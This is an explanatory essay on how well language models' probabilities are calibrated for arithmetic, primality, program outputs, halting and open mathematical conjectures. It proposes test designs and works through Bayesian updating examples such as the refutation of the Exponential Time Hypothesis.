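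Multiplication can also test whether a model is confident about the easily computed parts of an answer. Finding the last digit of 592 × 392 requires only 2 × 2, while the first digit of a product can depend on every digit of both factors. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral models without a chain of thought. They ran each question many times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and averaged the probability of the correct digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, Mistral 7B assigned an average probability of 99% to the correct first digit but only 22% to the correct last digit. Supplying all the earlier digits raised the probability for the last digit to 55%, although the last digit does not depend on them.

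Gambardella and colleagues think the models may round the factors. For example, rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the exact product, 232,064. High confidence in the first digit is then usually sensible, but low confidence in the last digit is a fault. In this example, the fault arose partly because the Llama models often ended the number too early. The study reports average probabilities of correct digits, which combine accuracy with confidence, so it does not show whether the models were calibrated.

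Token probabilities are also unreliable when the prompt states the odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a person drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. Other models often favored the color mentioned first, or the one mentioned second, regardless of the numbers. According to Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off always favored the larger number.

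Wagner and Abend's objection applies here, since a model that guesses the more likely color should say "red". The objection is weaker than usual because Lovering and colleagues instructed the chat models to match the numbers.

Published calibration results for primality are hard to find. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025) notes that earlier neural networks had limited success reproducing the distribution of primes. This is evidence about prediction, and it doesn't show whether a chat model would assign a credence near 0.43% to a random 100-digit number being prime.

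### What small networks learn about numbers

Researchers can often work out which shortcuts a small transformer has learned if they train it from scratch on number theory. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained networks to recognize squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1. About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree. The networks received only each number's remainders when divided by the first 100 primes, which don't directly show whether it is divisible by 4 or 9. They were right 70.6% of the time.

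With only the remainders for 2 and 3, the networks reached 70.1% accuracy. Lowry-Duda explained this by showing that an odd number has an 81% chance of being squarefree and an even one only a 41% chance. Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is therefore right about 70.3% of the time. A reasoner who has checked only whether a number is even should assign these same probabilities, 81% if it is odd and 41% if it is even. Lowry-Duda measured how often the networks were right but not whether their probabilities matched these figures.

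He also trained networks on the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers with a square factor. For other numbers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. The networks reached 51% accuracy, compared with 39% for always answering 0, but all the improvement came from detecting square factors. They did no better than chance at telling 1 from −1.

For a reasoner who can't factor the number, 50% for each sign is probably the right credence. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) proved a limit on simple networks that receive a number's digits or remainders and learn by a noisy version of the usual training procedure. If the training effort grows only polynomially with the size of the input, their chance of noticeably outperforming a constant answer of 0 shrinks toward zero. The proof does not cover a modern transformer that learns its own representation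 of numbers, though Pozdnyakov expects such a transformer to fail too.

Other shortcuts produce predictable errors. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) describes small transformers that learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one on the list that divided both inputs. If the list contains 2 but not 3 or 6, the network answers 2 for the pair 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6. Networks trained on evenly distributed numbers learned at most 38 of the first 100 possible answers. Changing the training distribution raised this to 91.

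Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, tested transformers on a calculation with loops. It starts from an odd number n, replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves it until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and 13. The transformers had to produce the final number without writing the steps. Their accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%, depending on the base in which they received the numbers.

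Every network learned the same classes of inputs in the same order, and the last binary digits of the input determined its class. The base-11 network was 37% accurate overall. It was right at least 96% of the time for numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and less than 1% of the time for all others. In over 90% of the networks' errors, the arithmetic was correct but one of the loops ran for the wrong number of steps.

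If the base-11 network had 37% confidence in every answer, it would be well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.23. If its confidence were near 100% for the classes it had learned and near 0% for the rest, its score would be close to zero. Charton and Narayanan measured accuracy and analyzed the errors, so their results do not show whether the networks assigned higher probabilities to their answers on the learned classes.

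A learned shortcut can also match one that mathematicians use. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions, and can be very hard to compute. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to tell rank 0 from rank 1, using numbers derived from counting solutions in remainder arithmetic. The transformer was right more than 99% of the time, even for curves with no close relatives in the training data. The input weights of its most useful neuron closely matched those in a formula that number theorists already used to estimate ranks.

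*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) describes networks that predict the next number from a generator whose output looks random. Separate components of these networks sort numbers by their remainders modulo different primes, and the networks use these remainders to make their predictions. Giving every possible next value the same probability is sensible only for a reasoner that hasn't learned such a method.

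### Predicting what a program will print

A program and its input determine the output, so a model that has to predict the output without running the code faces logical uncertainty. CRUXEval, a common test of this ability, contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. On 200 of its output questions, *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports that models with about 7 billion parameters, answering without a chain of thought, had accuracies from 17.5% for Llama 2 to 45.5% for DeepSeek-Coder.

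A model that predicts a program's output correctly may have guessed by luck. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes REval, a test in which the model must also predict which line runs next and what value a variable has. REval lowers a model's score if the model gets the final output right after getting an earlier step wrong.

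Models are generally less accurate on longer computations, but the size of the effect varies widely. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found only a weak correlation (−0.13) between accuracy and the number of decisions a program makes as it runs. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) found stronger correlations between success and the number of functions that call one another (−0.61 for predicting loops and −0.47 for predicting branches). In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026), models wrote out the steps of very simple idealized computers, and their accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 steps.

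A model's confidence should fall along with its accuracy. After enough steps, its credence in an output should approach the frequency of that output among similar programs, which is 50% for a single bit that looks random. The studies of program length above report accuracy but not stated probabilities, so they do not show whether confidence falls at the right rate.

### Predicting whether a program will stop

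No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but many individual cases are easy. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a competition for software verification tools. About 66% of the programs stop on every input. Models had to answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If they answered "does not terminate", they also had to describe an endless run in a form that a separate program could check.

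GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made few errors in predicting whether programs stop. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, were 0.98 for programs that stop and at least 0.96 for those that don't. Proving the answer was much harder. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program would not stop, the description it gave passed the check only 41% of the time. A model can therefore have good reason for high credence in a claim it can't prove.

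The competition's scoring rules work like bets. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" earns nothing. With credence p that the program stops, a model gains on average by saying so only if

2p − 32(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to be above 94%. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if the supporting description passes the check, and a wrong one loses 16. If 41% of the descriptions for correct answers pass, a model should give that answer only when its credence is above about 97.5%.

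Sultan and colleagues also sampled ten answers per program and replaced them with "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's competition score from 225 to 2,895, so disagreement between samples was a useful warning of error. Samples disagreed on 3% of programs for GPT-5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23% for Qwen3-32B. Sultan and colleagues describe the rate of "unknown" answers as a measure of calibration, but they did not compare stated probabilities with outcomes. They found lower scores on longer programs but did not report whether the samples also disagreed more often.

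Running a program for a while cannot show that it will never stop. *CWM* (2025), which presents a model trained on records of running programs, gives the example of a program that stops after 7.5 million years. A tester who labeled programs using a time limit would wrongly mark it as endless. On a simpler termination test, CWM and Qwen3 with reasoning answered correctly about 94% of the time. This test, too, measured only accuracy.

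### Memorized and frequent answers

A test of a model's credences can be misleading if the model has memorized the answers. Many web pages list the first million digits of π, and a model that has memorized some of them may correctly give a digit a credence near 100%. A model may also have memorized famous primes such as 2¹²⁷ − 1. A tester can avoid both problems by asking about digits of the square roots of random numbers and by drawing new large numbers for the questions about primes.

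A model may have memorized the correct percentage itself. For example, it could give 10% for any digit of π because its training text often describes the digits as seemingly random. It is less likely to have memorized the probability that three neighboring digits add up to 10. If the digits behave randomly, that probability is 6.3%, because 63 of the 1,000 possible triples have this sum.

Models can also give a wrong answer because it is more common in text than the correct one. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on tasks where it should not matter how common the answer is. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also made counting errors when the answer was 29, which is rarer in text than 30. These were older models with simple prompts, so the effect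 may be smaller in current models that reason before answering. But a test should still use every digit equally often and include some correct probabilities that are not round numbers.

Earlier answers in a conversation can have a similar effect. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-3.5 a repeating pattern of coin flips, and the model switched abruptly from random-looking continuations to copying the pattern. Each question about a digit therefore needs a new conversation.

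### Why running code does not remove the uncertainty

Code execution changes which answers a model can work out and which it has to estimate. With it, a model can check almost at once whether a 100-digit number is prime, but it still can't finish running a program that would take a million years. An evaluation therefore has to fix the number of tokens, the running time and the tools.

A program can run for many steps and still have an output that is easy to work out. For example, a program might repeatedly replace x with the remainder of x² + 7 after division by 1,000,003. Only 1,000,003 values are possible, so the sequence has to repeat, usually within a few thousand steps. A model that writes code to find the cycle can work out the value after a trillion steps without running them all.

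A test also needs claims that are too hard for the model but not for the tester, who has to know the answers. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a suitable puzzle in 1996. The tester multiplies two large secret primes to get N. The model has to estimate the last digit of the number you get by starting with 2 and squaring a trillion times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. Anyone who knows the primes can use a shortcut to find the answer in well under a second. Without a way to find the primes, the model has to do the squarings one after another. At a million per second, that takes about 12 days, so a model with ten seconds of computing time should give each possible last digit a probability of about 10%.

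### A small test

A reader could run the following test on a model, using 100 random claims for each setting. The tester asks only for the probability that the claim is true, to one decimal place, and tells the model not to use tools or write out its reasoning. If the model normally reasons before answering, the tester should turn that off where possible. The reference credences for the primes apply when the prompt lists the divisors the tester has ruled out.

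| Claim | Settings | Reference credence |
|---|---|---|
| The 5,000th decimal digit of √n is d, where n is a random eight-digit number that is not a perfect square | Each digit d from 0 to 9 equally often | 10% |
| The 5,000th, 5,001st and 5,002nd decimal digits of √n add up to 10 | New values of n | 6.3% |
| A random number that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide is prime | 12 digits, 24 digits, 100 digits | 16.3%, 8.0%, 1.9% |
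| Starting from a random six-digit x, the value is odd after T rounds of replacing x with the remainder of x² + 7 after division by 1,000,003 | T = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | Near 0% or 100% while the model can follow the steps, then 50% |

For digits and primes, the tester should first compare the model's average credence with the reference, because outcomes alone are too noisy in small samples. Among 100 claims that each have a 10% chance of being true, anywhere from 4 to 16 will usually be true. An average near 10% can also hide answers of 0% and 20%, so the tester should look at the individual credences too.

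A credence can differ from the reference without being wrong. The model may have found that 11 divides a number and lowered its credence that the number is prime to 0%. If the model's Brier score is better than the score from always giving the reference credence, by more than chance would explain, the model has found useful information. If its score is worse, the differences are errors.

For the program, the tester should record how often the answer the model rates more likely is correct at each T, and compare this with the model's confidence in that answer. Accuracy should fall toward 50% as T grows. A model that still reports 95% confidence at T = 1,000 but is right only half the time is not accounting for the limit of its computation. The tester can repeat the test with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and again with ten seconds of code execution. With code, the model should settle every claim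 in the table, so the tester needs to add Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's puzzle to see whether the model's credences return to 10% when the computation is too long.

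## Credences on open mathematical conjectures

A tester can't look up or compute the answer to an open conjecture, as they can for a claim about a digit or a prime. They can only record the model's credence and wait for somebody to prove or refute the conjecture, which used to take decades. In 2026 AI systems settled so many open problems that researchers could begin to score models' forecasts about research mathematics within weeks.

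### Forecasts on a hundred conjectures

In the most direct test so far, a model forecast its own success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. All came from geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study objects such as soap films and shrinking surfaces. Half were little known and half were moderately well known. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each a probability of success between 50% and 99%. Until September 1, instances of the same model family tried to prove or refute all 100, using web search and computation. The solutions come with proofs in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, though some of these proofs assume standard geometric facts that Lean's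 library does not yet contain.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 conjectures from their main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had found two of these solutions while preparing the list, and mathematicians had published the other six. Three more entries did not state a clear true-or-false question. The last two left out a condition that the original conjecture needed. One of them concerned an equation with a parameter a, and its statement accidentally allowed a = 0, which makes the equation hold automatically. The model refuted the claim as written, but this did not settle the intended conjecture.

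Of the remaining 87 conjectures, the model resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093, although nobody knew in advance to use 10.3%. The exclusions hardly changed the score, which was 0.346 for the full list of 100.

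The forecasts were better at ranking the conjectures than at assigning probabilities. Their AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the ranking to choose which problems to give the model, while ignoring the probabilities themselves.

The evidence for this ranking ability is thin, however, because the nine successes came from only about six ideas. One argument settled two conjectures about magnetic fields, and another settled three closely related conjectures. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also don't report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have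 made its ranking look better.

Many of the failures occurred because the model reduced a conjecture to a simpler claim and then treated the reduction as nearly a proof. Its 90% forecast was for a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove. It gave 85% to another that it reduced to whether two particular numbers were positive or negative, which it did not determine. A plan with five independent steps that each have an 80% chance of working succeeds only about 33% of the time, so a forecaster who judges a plausible plan by its easiest step will be far too confident.

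Because the model chose the problems itself, the result is only limited evidence about its forecasts in general. Suppose a model considers 2,000 problems, each with a 10% chance of success, and estimates 62% for 100 of them and about 7% for the rest. Its estimates average about 10%, which matches the true rate. But if a tester asks only for the 100 problems it rates highest, the forecasts will average 62% and only about 10% of the problems will succeed, much as in this study. A calibrated model would still have passed, because about 62% of the problems it rates at 62% should succeed. The study therefore shows that the model's high forecasts were wrong, but not that it overestimates its chances on an average problem. The request for 100 problems may also have raised the forecasts, if the model didn't know of 100 that met the 50% threshold.

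### Resolving a conjecture and believing it

These forecasts give the probability that the model will resolve a conjecture, not the probability that the conjecture is true. One of the nine successes was the conjecture that there are limits on the area and other quantities of certain surfaces of constant mean curvature, a class that includes soap bubbles. The model gave itself a 55% chance of resolving it, then found a family of examples that broke every limit of the predicted kind. The forecast counted as a success because disproving the conjecture resolved it.

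A forecast of success only loosely constrains a credence in truth. If a model gives probability a to finding a correct proof and b to finding a correct refutation, its forecast of success is a + b, and coherence requires

a ≤ P(true) ≤ 1 − b.

If a model forecasts a 70% chance that a conjecture will be settled, with 50% for a proof and 20% for a refutation, its credence in the conjecture could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Khaitan and colleagues did not ask the model to divide its forecasts this way, so we cannot tell from their data how strongly it believed any of the conjectures.

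No published study seems to have scored the probabilities that language models assign to open conjectures. The available evidence consists of how often models resolve conjectures, how often conjectures turn out to be false, and a few famous cases.

### How often models resolve open problems

A forecaster who knows nothing special about a problem should start from the success rate on similar problems. Adamczewski (2026) measured such a rate in *OEIS Open*, using 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model resolves it by submitting a checked proof of either the statement or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100 with a budget of $200 per conjecture.

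Other collections gave much lower rates. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and on October 6 released results on 372 of them (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). About 63% of these results were full solutions, and most of the others settled special cases.

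| Source | Problems | Attempted | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Integer sequences, $50 each | 492 | 147 (30%) |
| Adamczewski | Random subset, $200 each | 100 | 44 (44%) |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Geometric analysis, chosen by the model | 87 | 9 (10%) |
| Leech and colleagues | OpenAI's list of major open problems | About 4,000 | 372 (9%), including partial results |
| Quanta Magazine | Erdős problems stated in formal logic | 353 | 9 (3%) |

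The rates differ partly because the problems differ. The integer-sequence conjectures are obscure. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% concern sequences whose database entries list no references. Google's Gemini had selected the conjectures as good candidates for automated proof and left out famous problems. The rates also depend on budget. Adamczewski found that spending ten times as much raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. A forecast of success therefore needs a stated budget, unlike a credence that a conjecture is true.

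In geometric analysis, a crude base rate would have been more accurate than the model's forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.351. Assigning all 87 conjectures the 2.5% rate from the Erdős problems, which was public by May, would have scored 0.099, and assigning them the 30% rate for integer sequences would have scored 0.131. However, neither set of problems resembles geometric analysis very closely.

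### How often conjectures turn out to be false

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share for OpenAI's October release, in which 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

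These figures suggest a starting credence of 75% to 80% for a well-known conjecture that somebody is about to settle. The estimate is rough because some open problems are questions with no conjectured answer, which a proof could settle either way.

Little-known conjectures may be false more often than well-known ones. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints, one per paper, and gave them to a series of OpenAI models. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new instance of the same model accepted 84% of these, but no experts checked them. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the totals as counts of solved problems.

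Many of the counterexamples depended on the wording of a conjecture. In one case the model offered the trivial group, which has a single element, and in another a graph with a single point. Whoever posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases but didn't say so. In the first two rounds, model reviewers classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as standard examples that any specialist would try. The third round used the strongest model on the remaining conjectures, and proofs outnumbered counterexamples 11 to 6.

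A credence in a conjecture depends on whether "the conjecture" means the printed sentence or the claim its author had in mind. A model could reasonably give 50% to the sentence and 80% to the intended claim. The same problem affects the integer sequences, where Adamczewski expects some Lean statements don't match the original conjectures.

When Jenne and colleagues built their collection for the preprint study, a model scored each conjecture from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be solved in the near term. Conjectures that the solvers later proved had an average score of 0.34, and those that stayed unresolved averaged 0.26. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped so much that the score was little help in predicting whether a particular conjecture would be proved.

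### The settlements of 2026 as test questions

Five famous conjectures settled in 2026, three of them false, could serve as test questions. The unit distance conjecture, Erdős's claim about pairs of points in a plane, was disproved in May. In July a three-dimensional counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. In October OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. The same month, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that, for a certain kind of puzzle, it is as hard as solving 3-SAT to tell puzzles where almost all the conditions can hold together from those where almost none can. The Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of the primes, was proved in November. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to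 be a human mathematician?*, describes the announcement as a four-page note with a Lean proof of 17 million lines.

Experts rarely wrote down numerical credences in these conjectures beforehand, but they did record opinions. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that the unit distance conjecture was widely believed. Boaz Barak wrote in *Truth vs Proof* (2012), on the blog Windows on Theory, that there was no consensus on the Unique Games Conjecture in 2012. The abstract for *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, reports no consensus on ETH. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow thought that nobody could be completely confident in the Unique Games Conjecture or a stronger version of ETH, but that a refutation was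 unlikely in the near future.

Other recorded opinions concern when a proof would arrive. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls that in January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 10 to 20 years. He wrote this after the proof had appeared, so it is a recollection, not a dated forecast. A mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had regarded a proof of a weakened Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction" before OpenAI released one in October. Anyone who believed the Riemann hypothesis had to believe the weaker version at least as strongly, so the surprise was that somebody could prove it.

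Whether P = NP is still an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most experts think NP is larger. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a 20% credence that the two are equal, and Fortnow responded in a post on Computational Complexity (2018) that this was nearly 20 points too high. According to a quotation on Stack Exchange, Williams cautioned that his figures were not rigorous and that their relative sizes mattered more. An early poll by Gasarch reached exactly 100 theorists, as he recalls in *The Second P =? NP Poll*. Nine thought that P = NP and 22 gave no opinion, but the 9% share does not show that any theorist's credence was 9%.

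No dated credences from language models on these five conjectures seem to be public. A tester could still ask for a credence from an older model whose training data ended before the conjecture was settled. The tester would have to turn off web search and check that the developer had not added newer text in later training. The wording of the question would also matter, because the July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture does not cover the two-dimensional case.

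A harder problem is that the tester already knows the answers when choosing the questions. Three of these five famous conjectures were false, a much higher share than in the broader counts. On these five, a model that gives every conjecture 40% gets a Brier score of 0.24, while one that gives every conjecture 80% gets 0.40 (lower is better). On a large set in which 80% of the conjectures are true, the ranking reverses, with scores of 0.32 and 0.16.

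A model's credence may also simply repeat expert opinion. A model trained on papers that call the unit distance conjecture plausible will probably give it a high credence. If ten models all give it 90%, they have made one mistake, learned from the same literature, rather than ten independent ones. A model that gave the Riemann hypothesis 95% may likewise have only repeated what number theorists wrote. To find out whether a model has any judgment of its own, a tester needs conjectures on which nobody has published an opinion, such as those about obscure integer sequences.

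### How to test credences in truth

A better test would start with several hundred conjectures that are open on a fixed date, drawn at random from a source such as recent preprints or the integer-sequence database. Experts would check that each formal statement matches the intended claim. The tester would then ask a model, in separate conversations and without tools, for four probabilities:

- that the conjecture is true
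- that somebody will prove or refute it within a year
- that it is true, supposing that somebody does settle it within a year
- that this model will settle it with a budget of $50

The tester needs the third question because only settled conjectures can be scored, and they are not a random sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and a model correctly gives each a credence of 80%. Within a year, solvers prove 20% of the true ones and refute 50% of the false ones, since a small counterexample is often easier to find than a proof. That makes 160 proofs and 100 refutations, so only 62% of the settled conjectures are true. The model therefore looks overconfident by 18 points, although its credences were right. Its answer to the third question should have been 62%, and the tester can score that answer fairly.

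The tester should publish the credences before the year begins and then let the strongest available systems work on all the conjectures with equal budgets. At the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8, a set of 500 conjectures would yield about 150 outcomes. The tester should count related conjectures as a group, as in the analysis of the magnetic-field problems, and should compare the model's scores with those of simple baselines, such as a constant credence of 80% and a forecast based only on the literature about each conjecture.

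The prompt may need two versions, one that says the conjecture is open and one that doesn't. According to Quanta Magazine, two problem-solvers found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on an Erdős problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier. Telling a model that a conjecture is open could also change its credence. Some change is reasonable, because experts' failure to find a proof or a counterexample is evidence. But if the model already recognizes a famous problem, the statement adds no evidence and shouldn't change its credence.

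### Updating on the refutation of ETH

A settled conjecture can also test how a model revises related credences. If P = NP, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, so ETH is false. The reverse does not follow, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial. Suppose that before October 2026 a reasoner had a credence of 2% in P = NP and 10% in "ETH is false". The reasoner then learns only that ETH is false. Every case in which P = NP is also a case in which ETH is false, so

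P(P = NP | ETH is false) = P(P = NP) / P(ETH is false) = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20.

Of 100 equally likely cases, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true in 90, and P ≠ NP in all of those. Learning that ETH is false rules out those 90 and leaves ten, in two of which P = NP. The credence in P = NP therefore rises from 2% to 20%, even though nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

The result is very sensitive to small differences in the first credence. If that credence had been 1%, the answer would be 10%, and at 3% it would be 30%. A model that reports only whole percentages may be rounding away most of the information.

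In practice, nobody learned only that ETH is false. The refutation came with an algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. For n variables, apart from a polynomial factor, it takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The algorithm's exponent only has to grow more slowly than n to refute ETH, and it barely does. If logarithms are base 2 and the hidden constant is 1, the fraction log log n / √log n equals 1 at n = 65,536, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A polynomial-time algorithm would need an exponent of at most a constant multiple of log n, which is 256 at that size.

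Bayes' rule takes such details into account. Among the cases in which ETH is false, the odds of P = NP are 2 to 8. Let r be the probability of seeing this particular refutation if P = NP, divided by its probability if ETH is false but P differs from NP. The new odds are then

(2/8) × r.

| r | Credence in P = NP after the refutation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 11% |
| 1/12 | 2% |

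There is a good reason to set r below 1. If P = NP, researchers looking for faster algorithms might have found a polynomial-time one, or at least one much faster than this. If P ≠ NP, any algorithm that refutes ETH must take superpolynomial time. But to bring the credence back to 2%, a refutation this weak would have to be about twelve times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP.

Other details favor a larger r. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a document that Gasarch wrote two years earlier. Among the reasons for believing that P differs from NP, he lists that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, which he considers worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The same kind of failure had supported ETH. Other researchers posted simpler refutations within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another a month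 later. If experts missed a fairly simple argument for more than 25 years, their failure to find a polynomial algorithm is weaker evidence than it seemed.

An argument used to set the original 2% credence should not be used again to lower r, because that counts it twice. One example is in Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, which describes two large families of problems, those known to be in P and those as hard as 3-SAT. A single efficient translation from the hard family into the easy one would prove P = NP. Researchers have found many connections within each family but no such translation. This is a strong reason for a low starting credence, and the new algorithm does not provide the missing translation.

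After the refutation, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI will not settle P versus NP soon. This view is compatible with any of the credences in the table, because it concerns the timing of a proof.

A tester could run this update on a model whose training ended before October 2026. The tester would first ask for the model's credences in P = NP and in "ETH is false". In a second conversation, the tester would tell the model only that ETH is false and ask about P = NP again. In a third, the tester would add the algorithm's running time. The second answer should be close to the first credence in P = NP divided by the credence in "ETH is false". The third may reasonably be higher or lower. The tester can look up the value of r it implies in the table and compare that value with the reasons the model gives.

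## How credences change while a model thinks

As a model works through a problem on its own, its credence in an answer can go from 10% to 99% over a few thousand tokens, even though it receives no outside news, such as hearing that ETH is false. This change can be sensible as long as the model could not have predicted its direction, because a model that already expects to end up at 99% should be near 99% now.

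### The martingale property

Let H be a claim, and let e stand for any one of the possible results of an observation. A Bayesian who sees the result e moves from P(H) to P(H | e). Before the observation, the expected value of the new credence is

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e)

= P(H).

The first line uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one of the results will occur. So the expected future credence equals the present one, which is the martingale property.

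For example, a detective has 30% credence that a suspect is guilty and is waiting for a fingerprint test. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a match, which would raise her credence to 60%. If the prints don't match, her credence must fall to 10%, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. The property allows revisions of any size, as long as the possible rises and falls balance when weighted by their probabilities.

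### Thinking without new evidence

The proof applies to a Bayesian who receives evidence, not to a reasoner who merely thinks. A logically omniscient Bayesian already knows the result of every calculation, so each e has probability 0 or 1 and thinking never changes a credence. A limited reasoner does learn from calculating, but the proof also requires its credences in the claim and in the possible results to be consistent with each other, and they may not be. The reasoner may not even be able to list the possible results, as the detective can when the fingerprints will either match or not. A mathematician working on a conjecture, for example, can't list the arguments that might occur to her.

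Logical inductors supply a separate justification. Garrabrant and colleagues call the relevant theorem "no expected net update". Take any sequence of claims that an efficient procedure lists, and a rule that assigns to each day n a later day m, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)],

where the right-hand side is the price that the inductor expects, on day n, to give the claim on day m. The gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. A trading argument shows why predictable changes cannot last. Suppose the price of some recognizable kind of claim regularly rose from 40 cents on day n to 50 cents on day 2n. A trader could buy at 40 cents, sell at 50, and repeat this with later claims for as long as the pattern continued.

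A reasoner's credence can equal its expected future credence even if it has no confidence in its own thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives a claim 50% and is certain that its future self will work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected future credence is still 50%. A further theorem rules this out for logical inductors. Roughly, an inductor that learns that its future credence in a claim will be above 95% gives the claim at least 95% now. The exceptions are claims about the future credence itself. If a claim is true exactly when the inductor's future credence in it is below 50%, learning that this credence will be 50% or more refutes the claim. The theorem therefore assumes that the inductor sees its future credences only with limited precision.

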